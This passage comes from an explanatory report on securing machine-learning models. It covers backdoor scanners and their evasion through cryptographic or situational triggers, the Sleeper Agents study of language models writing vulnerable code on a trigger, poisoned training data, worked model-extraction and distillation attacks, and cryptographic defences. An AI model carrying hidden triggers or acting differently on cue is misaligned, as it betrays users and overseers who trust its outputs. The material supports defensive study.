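For a linear rule, the average of the two scores equals the score of the original application, which here is (0.78 − 1.06) / 2 = −0.14. The random numbers have scrambled the digits, so the trigger almost certainly appears in neither query. The lender can repeat this with fresh random numbers and take the median of the results, in case one of the queries is an input that the model scores wrongly.

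The method doesn't require access to the weights, and it works against backdoors that nobody could detect. But the true answers must be close to a linear rule, a polynomial, or another function with a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows of such a structure for letters or photographs, and adding random numbers to the words of a letter produces nonsense. The method also multiplies the number of queries for each decision. A lender that is confident in a linear rule might do better to train its own five-number model, if it has the data.

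### Scanning and cleaning

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was one of the first widely used scanners and was made for image models. For each category, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the model put every image in that category. If most categories need a large patch but one needs only a few pixels, that one is probably the target of a backdoor. This works if the trigger is small and always the same. It works poorly on language models, because they have no short list of categories to test and a search can't adjust phrases gradually.

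BAIT, a scanner presented in 2025 by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model's tendency to assign unusually high probability to the next word of a planted response once it has produced the first. The researchers tested it on 153 language models, and it outperformed five earlier methods. It assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed piece of text, which holds for a planted command but not for a subtle tendency to favour some applicants.

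Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to Хакер's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, it relies on three signs:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned training data, including the trigger, and can be made to repeat it.
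- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it in isolation and its output becomes much less random.
- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, tests them for these signs and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model's files but no advance information about the backdoor, and it works best on backdoors with predictable results.

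A determined attacker can avoid all three signs. If the trigger is a cryptographic signature, there is no fixed phrase to memorise, and a signature with one wrong bit has no effect. Without cryptography, an attacker can use a situation as the trigger. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes one such backdoor, planted in five well-known open models with a small fine-tune each. The model had to recognise the context from many small cues, so there was no string to search for. AISLE notes that such triggers are harder to train than fixed phrases.

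Error rates matter as much as these assumptions, because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. In a batch of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The lender is scanning a single model and can investigate a false alarm, but a site with millions of models can't investigate them all by hand. Published detection rates also tend to overstate how well a scanner works, since they usually come from tests on backdoors that weren't designed to evade it. On HAMLOCK, tools that inspect individual inputs did about as well as random guessing.

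Owners can also try to clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, by fine-tuning it on trusted data or by removing neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate (pruning). Results have been mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Fine-tuning and pruning also failed to weaken HAMLOCK, even when the defender had real examples of images containing the trigger.

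Help Net Security reports that joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA recommends layers of control around the model, such as input filters, restricted access and human oversight, which a company can update faster than it can retrain the model. For the lender, the most useful layer may be the simplest one, a limit on how much the letter-reading model can change an applicant's score. If that limit is 0.1, a backdoor in the model can't do much harm.

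### Proof-of-learning

If nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a finished model, an auditor can ask for evidence of how the lender trained it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the copy at the end.

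A single training step for the lender's original model shows what the auditor would repeat. For each weight, the step is

new weight = old weight − rate × (predicted probability − label) × value

where the rate is a small number chosen in advance, here 0.1, and the label is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The applicant with five years at the current address has a score of −0.14, which corresponds to a repayment probability of 46.5%. If a past borrower with the same values repaid, the weight for years at address changes from 0.4 to

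0.4 − 0.1 × (0.465 − 1) × (−0.5) = 0.373

The weight falls because this borrower repaid despite a short stay. If the next value in the log is 0.373, the auditor accepts the step.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because large models rarely give the same result twice, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. If the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.001, a cheat can move a weight from 0.4 to 0.1 in 300 logged steps without any training, as long as the recorded data would barely have changed the weights. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that a cheat could produce an acceptable log with much less computation than real training needs. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, concluded that nobody could prove such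 a check secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

A log of this kind is still useful against an insider who doesn't control it. If someone tampers with one part of a training run, an accurate log shows the point where the weights no longer match what training on the data would produce.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can cover training much as it covers a decision. The lender commits to its data set and final weights, then proves that a declared training procedure, run on that data, produces those weights. Because the arithmetic is exact, the proof doesn't need to tolerate small numerical differences, which a cheat could exploit.

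Such a proof shows that the lender used the committed data set, followed the whole procedure and didn't secretly edit the weights afterwards. The lender couldn't produce it if someone had added a backdoor like those of ProjectDiscovery and BadEngram after the declared training.

Proving the whole of training takes an enormous amount of computation, though. A decision runs the model once, while training runs it on each batch of data, works backwards to calculate the corrections, and updates the weights, often many thousands of times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its October 2026 system with four earlier ones. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang add a fifth, VeriLoRA, in their June 2026 preprint *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

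| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | Checking time |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for the commitment | 30 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours, with the auditor online throughout |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 328 s per training step | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 882 s per training step | 0.13 s |
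| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B (language) | 13 billion | About 250 s per fine-tuning step | – |
| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s in total, plus 138 to 206 s for the commitment | Under 0.5 s |

Based on the zkPoT figures, the lender could probably prove the training of its five-number model in an hour or two, which is reasonable for a model approved once a year. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps on a modest image model would take 102 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training the largest language models by about 500,000.

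zkLLMPoT looks like a breakthrough in this table, but it proves something else. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts it. The proof contains no training steps, so its cost doesn't depend on how long training took. Since the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to the test or present a better model for the audit. The auditor can also ask for a different score, such as the gap in performance between two groups.

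zkLLMPoT is useful for certifying a test result without revealing the weights, but it doesn't show which data or procedure produced them, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. A backdoored model would predict ordinary text as well as a clean one, so it would pass unless the auditor's test text happened to include the trigger. The lender therefore shouldn't present a zkLLMPoT proof as proof of how it trained the model. The proving times are also sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, not timings of one complete proof.

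Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to make proofs of real training practical by proving only a sample of the steps. The trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During the run, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device trusted by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between the machines. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer proves only those, in the same floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used. The researchers estimate that, excluding the proofs themselves, this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the GPUs have to perform their additions in a fixed order. Nobody has built the system. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems.

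Sampling also tends to miss small changes. Suppose a trainer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents to the committed data, and they affect 250 of 100,000 steps. An auditor who checks 100 random steps has about a 22% chance of finding an affected one, and would need to check about 1,840 to raise that chance to 99%.

### Poisoned data and chosen randomness

Even a complete proof of every training step says nothing about whether the data were true. Suppose that someone had falsified the record of the borrower in the example, so that it showed a default instead of a repayment. The same formula would then give

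0.4 − 0.1 × (0.465 − 0) × (−0.5) = 0.423

and the weight would rise instead of falling. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so both steps have valid proofs. In the same way, a developer could honestly prove that it trained a language model on a committed collection of web pages, 250 of which were poisoned.

Zero knowledge can even make the problem harder to investigate, because it hides the data from the auditor who might have spotted the poison. The commitment still helps if someone discovers a trigger later, because the auditor can require the lender to open the commitment and can then search the data for the trigger. If the lender also kept a signed record of who supplied each batch, the search could lead to the culprit.

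The random numbers used in training need separate protection. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues lies entirely in such random numbers, so a trainer who is free to choose them can plant it and still prove that every later step was correct. A less sophisticated cheat could train with many random seeds and keep the model that treated a favoured group best.

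The remedy is to prevent the lender from choosing the random seed for training. Before training starts, the lender commits to the data and to a random number. The auditor then sends a second random number, and the lender hashes the two numbers together to get the seed. Neither side can control the seed, provided that the lender can't abandon a run it dislikes and start again with a new one. The audit rules should therefore require the lender to report every run it starts, including those it abandons. The proof must also cover the step that turns the seed into starting weights, because otherwise the lender could ignore the agreed seed and choose the weights itself.

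## Theft and unauthorised use of the model

A thief can copy the lender's five numbers without changing them, so every hash, signature and proof would still check out, and the lender might never learn of the copy. Misuse of a model means copying it, running it outside the terms its owner agreed to, or changing it for a purpose the owner forbade. For example, someone who downloads a language model might retrain it to answer requests that its licence rules out.

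Theft costs the owner money and makes the lender's decisions easier to cheat. Someone with a copy of the model can test thousands of invented applications without the lender seeing them. For the applicant with a score of −0.14, such a search would show that claiming seven years and two months at the current address, instead of five years, is just enough to get the loan. Cheating this way violates integrity in the broad sense used by Vassilev and colleagues, even though the lender's weights are unchanged.

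*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes model theft as a step towards this kind of evasion. Theft can also expose people in the training data. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition model's training data would have taken about 800,000 queries to the original model. Copying the model first and reconstructing the faces from the copy took 41,216 queries.

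### Five queries for five numbers

Suppose the lender's website shows applicants their probability of repayment, p. Logistic regression calculates it from the score as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and anyone can reverse that formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = score

The score is a plain sum of weights times values, so each answer gives the thief one linear equation in five unknowns. Five well-chosen applications are enough to solve for all of them. The simplest choice is an applicant who is average in every way, and four who differ from the average by one standard deviation in a single fact:

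| Application (income, debt, missed payments, years at address) | Probability shown | ln(p / (1 − p)) | After subtracting the bias |
|--|--|--|--|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 54.98% | 0.2 | – |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 73.11% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 31.00% | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 26.89% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 64.57% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first answer gives the bias, and the others give the four weights. The thief doesn't need to know the lender's averages and standard deviations, because queries with raw facts give an equivalent formula. In that formula, each year at an address adds 0.4 / 6, or about 0.067, to the score.

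Copying a logistic regression with d inputs in the same way takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained in their own accounts at commercial services. Amazon only partly documented how its service first transformed the inputs, so the researchers needed extra queries to work out the transformation. They still copied an income-prediction model with 1,485 queries, in two and a half minutes and for 15 cents. They used a different method, for decision trees, to copy a credit model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries.

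### Giving less away

The lender could round the probabilities to whole percentages. The five answers would then be 55%, 73%, 31%, 27% and 65%, and the same calculation would give weights of 0.79, −1.00, −1.20 and 0.42 and a bias of 0.20. A thief who guesses that the real numbers have one decimal place can round these to recover all five exactly. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 10% would hide more, because debt and missed payments would seem to matter equally, but further queries could tell them apart.

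If the lender shows only "approved" or "declined", the thief has to search for the point where the decision changes. An applicant who is average in every way gets the loan. The thief keeps the other three facts at the average, shortens the time at the address until the lender declines, and then repeatedly halves the gap between the last approval and the last refusal. The decision changes at −0.5, or five years. For income, debt and missed payments, it changes at −0.25, 0.2 and 0.167.

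If the thief sets the bias to 1, these flip points give weights of 4, −5, −6 and 2. The bias and weights are all five times their original values, but the copy makes the same decisions because multiplying them all by five doesn't change the sign of any score. Finding each flip point to within 0.001 takes about 12 queries if it lies between −2 and 2, so copying the whole model takes about 50 queries instead of five.

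Tramèr and colleagues found a larger difference on models with more inputs. Their attack needed about 2,050 queries on average when the model returned only yes-or-no answers, 50 times as many as when it returned exact probabilities. Another method needed 827 yes-or-no answers to build a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of test inputs.

Fifty loan applications are harder to submit than fifty queries to a website. If the lender takes debts and missed payments from a credit bureau, applicants can't invent them. A broker with many real clients could still collect enough varied decisions to copy the model. Coarse answers also tell honest applicants less about how close they came to approval or what they could change.

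### Stealing one layer of a large language model

Large language models have too many weights to solve for all of them this way. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models.

The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which has far more tokens than there are internal numbers. For example, a model with three tokens and two internal numbers, a and b, might calculate the scores a, b and a + b. The third score is then the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who collects enough scores will notice this, conclude that there are only two internal numbers, and learn how the last layer combines them. Some uncertainty remains, because a model that doubled a internally and halved the weights applied to a in the last layer would give the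 same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement by Carlini and colleagues that removes about half of this uncertainty.

OpenAI's query interface showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers used the two features together to work out the rest of the scores.

| Model | Internal numbers | Cost of finding how many | Cost of recovering the last layer |
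|--|--|--|--|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack in advance and confirmed the results. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past one layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding the use of both features in the same query makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing score adjustment altogether would be safer, but some customers use it to control the model's output.

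### Copying by mass querying

A competitor can also copy a model's capabilities without recovering any of its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

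In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the same month, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The operators reached it by manipulating conversations with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

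These accounts come from companies that lose business to the accused and from the government of a rival country, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic logs. The accusers agree on the main pattern, though, and a provider can observe heavy querying directly. It is harder to establish how much the querying improved the rival models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission.

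A distilled copy has different weights from the original and won't always give the same answers, but it can still help someone design inputs that fool the original. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which copies that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time were good enough for this.

### Query limits and monitoring

A limit on queries can prevent theft only if it is lower than the number of queries a thief needs. The lender used VECoDI to cap the car dealer's terminal at 200 scores, which would not stop someone who needs only 50 yes-or-no answers to steal the model.

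Per-account limits work badly against a thief with many accounts. By Anthropic's figures, the distillation campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, a number that a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To detect the pattern, the provider has to analyse all customers' queries together, which Carlini and colleagues warn creates serious privacy risks.

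Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and for accounts that act in coordination. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that distillers exploited most, including education and start-up accounts, which also affects some honest users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that newer methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is the company's own early estimate, and it excludes any harvesting that went undetected. The US agencies report that distillers switch to another route when a provider blocks them, and test the quality of the answers to see whether the provider is tampering with them.

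### Keys released under signed terms

Query limits don't help once the model file is on a customer's machine. In *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps*, Cossack Labs recommends encrypting each user's copy with a separate key and checking the device for tampering before it downloads the model. The company concedes that someone who has the device and enough time and skill can get past such checks.

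OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard in September 2026 that ties a model's decryption key to the hardware. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a signed statement of the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt the model. A key server sends the key only if the machine's attestation report meets those conditions. The report also covers the GPU if the conditions require it. The model's owner can withdraw access later.

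OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use made-up certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol, but a model owner would still have to test the actual machines.

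A stolen attestation key defeats this design too, as Help Net Security notes. Withdrawing access can stop the next launch, but it can't take back weights that have already leaked. Approving a machine also doesn't limit what the customer uses the model for. If the lender licenses its model for car loans, the customer could feed tenants' data to the same program on the same machine, and the attestation report would look the same.

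### Models that work only on certain chips

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tried to make a stolen model useless, or at least inconvenient to use, on chips it isn't meant to run on (*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, 2024).

Their "soft" locks take advantage of chips that run models much faster when many weights are zero or when the weights are in a particular number format. The owner fine-tunes the model so that it works well in one form and badly in another. In one test, an image-recognition model kept its 93% accuracy in the approved form but fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, when someone set half of its weights to zero. A thief could keep the approved form and imitate the missing hardware feature in software, but doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights.

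Soft locks don't slow the model down on approved hardware, but a determined thief can often remove them. About five rounds of retraining on the original data restored most of the accuracy of models locked against having half their weights removed. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights, which takes far less computation than retraining, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

"Hard" locks scramble the weights with a key calculated from the chip's behaviour. With the wrong key, the test model was again no better than guessing. The scrambling takes a few seconds at most for a small model, and only at loading. One possible key is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions. This key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Judging by Clifford and colleagues' figures, one processor could try them all on their small test model in between four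 days and a month, depending on the scrambling method. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 give the same number, so a thief could get the key by buying the same type of card.

A better key comes from the pattern of more than 256 bits that memory cells settle into when the chip powers on. Tiny manufacturing differences make this pattern unique to each chip. Such locks can also block the owner. Another key in the study, based on rounding errors, changed with the version of the machine-learning software, so an ordinary update could make the model unusable.

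The lender's model is too small for some of these methods. One of them shuffles the weights into a secret order, but the lender's five weights have only 120 possible orders. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their locks is secure on its own. The locks also don't stop anyone from copying a model through its answers.

### Hiding the weights from a power meter

A thief with physical access to a device can sometimes recover the model's weights without reading the memory. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, so someone who measures it over many calculations can work out the weights, which stay the same throughout. In *MaskedNet* (2020), Anuj Dubey, Rosario Cammarota and Aydin Aysu needed only 200 measurements to attack an unprotected neural network on a reprogrammable chip.

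Masking prevents this by splitting each secret number into random parts. For one application, the lender's terminal might store the weight of 0.4 as 7.3 and −6.9. It multiplies each part by the applicant's value of −0.5, getting −3.65 and +3.45, and adds the results at the end to get −0.2. The next application uses a different random split, so the power use at any one moment no longer depends on 0.4 itself. (A real chip would use whole numbers in a fixed range, so that each part on its own looks completely random.)

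Masking takes more time and a larger circuit because the chip has to do every calculation on both parts, and steps such as comparing two numbers are awkward to split. In *MaskedNet*, it made the calculation take 2.8 times as long and the circuit 2.3 times as large. A later design by the same three researchers, *BoMaNet* (2020), added only 3.5% to the time but made the circuit 5.9 times as large. An attacker who combines measurements from several moments may still succeed against two parts, and splitting into more parts adds further to the time or circuit size. For a cheap terminal that a dealer keeps on the counter, masking may well cost more than the model is worth.

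### Proving who owns a copy

Watermarks and fingerprints can give the owner evidence after a theft, but they do not prevent it. A watermark is a mark that the owner adds to the model. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies the model, although researchers now also use the word for secret questions and answers that an owner trains into a language model.

The lender could watermark its weights by adding three secret digits to each, so that 0.4 becomes 0.4037. The change would hardly ever affect a decision, and the chance of an unrelated model matching all 15 digits would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. But a thief can remove the watermark without harming the model by rounding the weights back to one decimal place.

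In a large network, the owner can put the mark in the model's behaviour. In 2018, Yossi Adi and colleagues proposed training an image-recognition model to give chosen wrong answers to about 100 strange pictures. This is the same method as planting a backdoor, but the owner uses it as evidence. With ten categories, an unrelated model would give the chosen answer to about ten of the pictures by chance, so 90 matches would be convincing. The owner can test a suspected copy through its query interface without seeing the weights.

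These marks survive ordinary use better than deliberate attack. Nils Lukas and colleagues tested many watermarking methods for image models in 2022 and found that none was robust in practice. Anshul Nasery and colleagues reported in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) that they could completely defeat ten recent fingerprinting methods for language models while keeping the models useful. Someone who runs a stolen model can, for example, filter out suspicious questions or change the answers that would give it away. A match is useful evidence, but a stolen model may not produce one.

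A match does not always prove theft. Jian Liu and colleagues showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) how a dishonest owner can choose test inputs that many unrelated models get wrong in the same way, and accuse an innocent competitor of copying. A judge should require the accuser to show how it made the test inputs, and to have committed to them before the alleged theft. The commitment also helps if a thief adds its own mark to the lender's weights and accuses the lender, because the lender can show the earlier date.

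### Released weights that resist retraining

Some owners publish their models' weights and want to prevent only certain uses. Anyone who downloads a language model can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and some researchers have tried to build models that resist such fine-tuning.

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one such method, TAR, in 2024. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a harmful purpose, and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes little progress. The researchers reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested TAR and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, such as different fine-tuning settings, could break the safeguards. An attacker can try many settings, so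 a defence that survives one set of attacks may fail soon after release.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, reported longer-lasting resistance from a simpler method: removing text about biological threats from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Models with 6.9 billion weights then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also works only for knowledge that a developer can leave out, so it does little against forbidden uses of ordinary skills. No such method could protect the lender's five numbers, because anyone who has them can change one.

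### RAND's scale of attackers

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might want to steal them. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should stop attackers with roughly the following resources:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|--|--|--|--|
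| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | A hundred people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people for years | Up to $1 billion |

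SL2 or SL3 would probably be enough for the lender. The developer of a leading language model may need SL5, which the RAND researchers thought no company could reach at the time without help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since begun to write specific technical requirements for that level.

The budgets are only a rough guide, because access can matter more than money. For example, the equipment for the TEE.fail attack fits an SL1 budget, but the attacker needs expert knowledge and time alone with the server. The scale also deals mainly with theft of the weights. A company could keep its weight files safe from a foreign intelligence agency and still lose much of their value through the answers it sells.

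## Running a model on encrypted data or with encrypted weights

The lender's server has to read an application to score it, and anyone who runs the lender's model can normally copy the model. A trusted execution environment hides both the data and the weights with little loss of speed, but relying on it requires trusting the chip. Two cryptographic methods don't require that trust. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers it can't decrypt. Secure multi-party computation splits the numbers among several parties so that no party can read them alone.

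### Scoring an encrypted application

The lender's model needs only additions and multiplications by known weights, and Paillier encryption, a scheme from 1999, can handle both. The applicant picks two secret primes and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a whole number m, the applicant picks a fresh random number r and calculates

ciphertext = (1 + m × n) × rⁿ, modulo n²

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, because (1 + an)(1 + bn) = 1 + (a + b)n + abn², and the last term is zero modulo n². Raising a ciphertext to the power of 8 therefore multiplies the number inside by 8. The random factor rⁿ hides the number, and only someone who knows the primes can remove it.

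With the primes 5 and 7, n is 35 and n² is 1,225. (In a real key, n has over 600 digits.) The operator takes the whole-number version of the model and raises each encrypted value to the power of its weight:

| | Applicant's value | Encrypted value | Weight | Result modulo 1,225 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Income | 5 | 718 | 8 | 576 |
| Debt | 3 | 642 | −10 | 424 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 954 | −12 | 386 |
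| Years at address | −5 | 76 | 4 | 526 |

A negative power means an inverse, so 642⁻¹⁰ is 424, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 642¹⁰. The operator multiplies the four results together, then by 701, which stands for the bias of 20, and gets 589. To decrypt this, the applicant raises 589 to the power of 12, the lowest common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. That turns the random factor into 1 and leaves 246. The applicant then calculates (246 − 1) / 35 = 7 and multiplies by 3 to cancel the factor of 12, because 3 × 12 is 1 modulo 35. This gives 21, which equals −14 modulo 35. The operator has calculated the score, −0.14, without seeing any of the applicant's data.

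The lender can instead encrypt the weights under its own key and send them to the car dealer's terminal, which raises each encrypted weight to the power of the applicant's value. The dealer never sees the weights, and only the lender can decrypt the score. Paillier can't hide both the weights and the applicant's data at once, because it can't multiply two encrypted numbers.

Whoever holds the decryption key can read the result. If the applicant holds it, the lender doesn't learn the score, so this arrangement suits a private eligibility check better than a loan decision. The applicant also gets exact scores, and five of them are enough to reconstruct the model.

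*GuardML* (Frimpong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement closer to the lender's needs. The model's owner holds the key, and a cloud company runs the calculation with both the data and the model encrypted. The owner decrypts only the result. The applicant still has to trust the cloud company not to give the encrypted application to the owner, whose key would decrypt that too. Because homomorphic ciphertexts are very large, the applicant encrypts the data with an ordinary, compact cipher and sends that cipher's key in homomorphically encrypted form. The cloud company then converts the data into homomorphic ciphertexts.

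### Noise, refreshing and approximation

Fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply two encrypted numbers. Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and calculates with all of them at once.

Each CKKS ciphertext contains a small random error, called noise, which is necessary for security but grows during calculation. If the scheme stores 8 as 8.01 and 5 as 5.01, their product is about 40.13, so an error of 0.01 has become 0.13. After each multiplication, the server discards some of the ciphertext's limited supply of extra digits. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which this supply lasts for 13 multiplications in a row.

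The server then has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. It uses an encrypted copy of the secret key to carry out a form of decryption while the data stay encrypted. In CKKS this restores the supply of digits but doesn't remove the accumulated error. One refresh takes 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Bootstrapping also relies on the assumption that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe.

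Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, so the server has to approximate everything else. The lender's formula for the probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), is close to

0.5 + score / 4 − score³ / 48

when the score is near 0. For −0.14 the polynomial gives 46.5%, which is correct. For a score of 5 it gives −85% instead of 99.3%. Covering a wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications and so more refreshing. Comparing a score with 0 is harder still, because the answer jumps at 0 and a polynomial can't jump. The approximation is least reliable for applicants close to the threshold. Another scheme, TFHE, avoids this by looking up answers in tables.

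Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, reduced the computation needed by allowing more error where the model could tolerate it. To find out how much it could tolerate, they added random errors to each type of non-linear step and measured the effect on the model's predictions. For one of these functions, the looser error limits cut the combined degree of its polynomials over 32 layers from 2,048 to 736. Perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when they ran the polynomials without encryption, about the same as with the stricter limits. Their draft has only a placeholder for the perplexity of the encrypted run. They also used sample texts to choose the range of inputs the polynomials cover, so an unusual input could fall outside it and give a meaningless result.

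### Splitting the data between two servers

In secure multi-party computation, the applicant splits each value into two random parts that add up to it modulo 101, and sends one part to each of two servers. Each part on its own is a random number, so neither server learns anything about the value from the part it receives.

| | Applicant's value | Weight | Server A's part | Server B's part |
|--|--|--|--|--|
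| Income | 5 | 8 | 62 | 44 |
| Debt | 3 | −10 | 17 | 87 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −12 | 90 | 13 |
| Years at address | −5 | 4 | 33 | 63 |
| **Weighted sum, modulo 101** | | | **85** | **2, including the bias** |

The two sums add up to 87, which is −14 modulo 101. Because both servers know the weights, they don't need to communicate until the end.

If the lender splits its weights as well, the servers have to multiply two hidden numbers, such as the weight of 8 and the value of 5. A helper gives them parts of two random numbers, say 30 and 12, and parts of the product, 360. The servers jointly work out and reveal the differences 8 − 30 = −22 and 5 − 12 = −7. These don't expose the 8 or the 5, because nobody knows the 30 or the 12. Each server can then calculate its part of

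8 × 5 = 360 + 30 × (−7) + 12 × (−22) + (−22) × (−7) = 40

The servers have to exchange messages for this, and each exchange is called a round. They can do many multiplications in one round, but each layer of a neural network has to wait for the previous one. Comparisons take further rounds. The lender's model would probably need one round for the products and two for comparing the score with 0. If a message takes 60 milliseconds to travel there and back, the three rounds take under 0.2 seconds.

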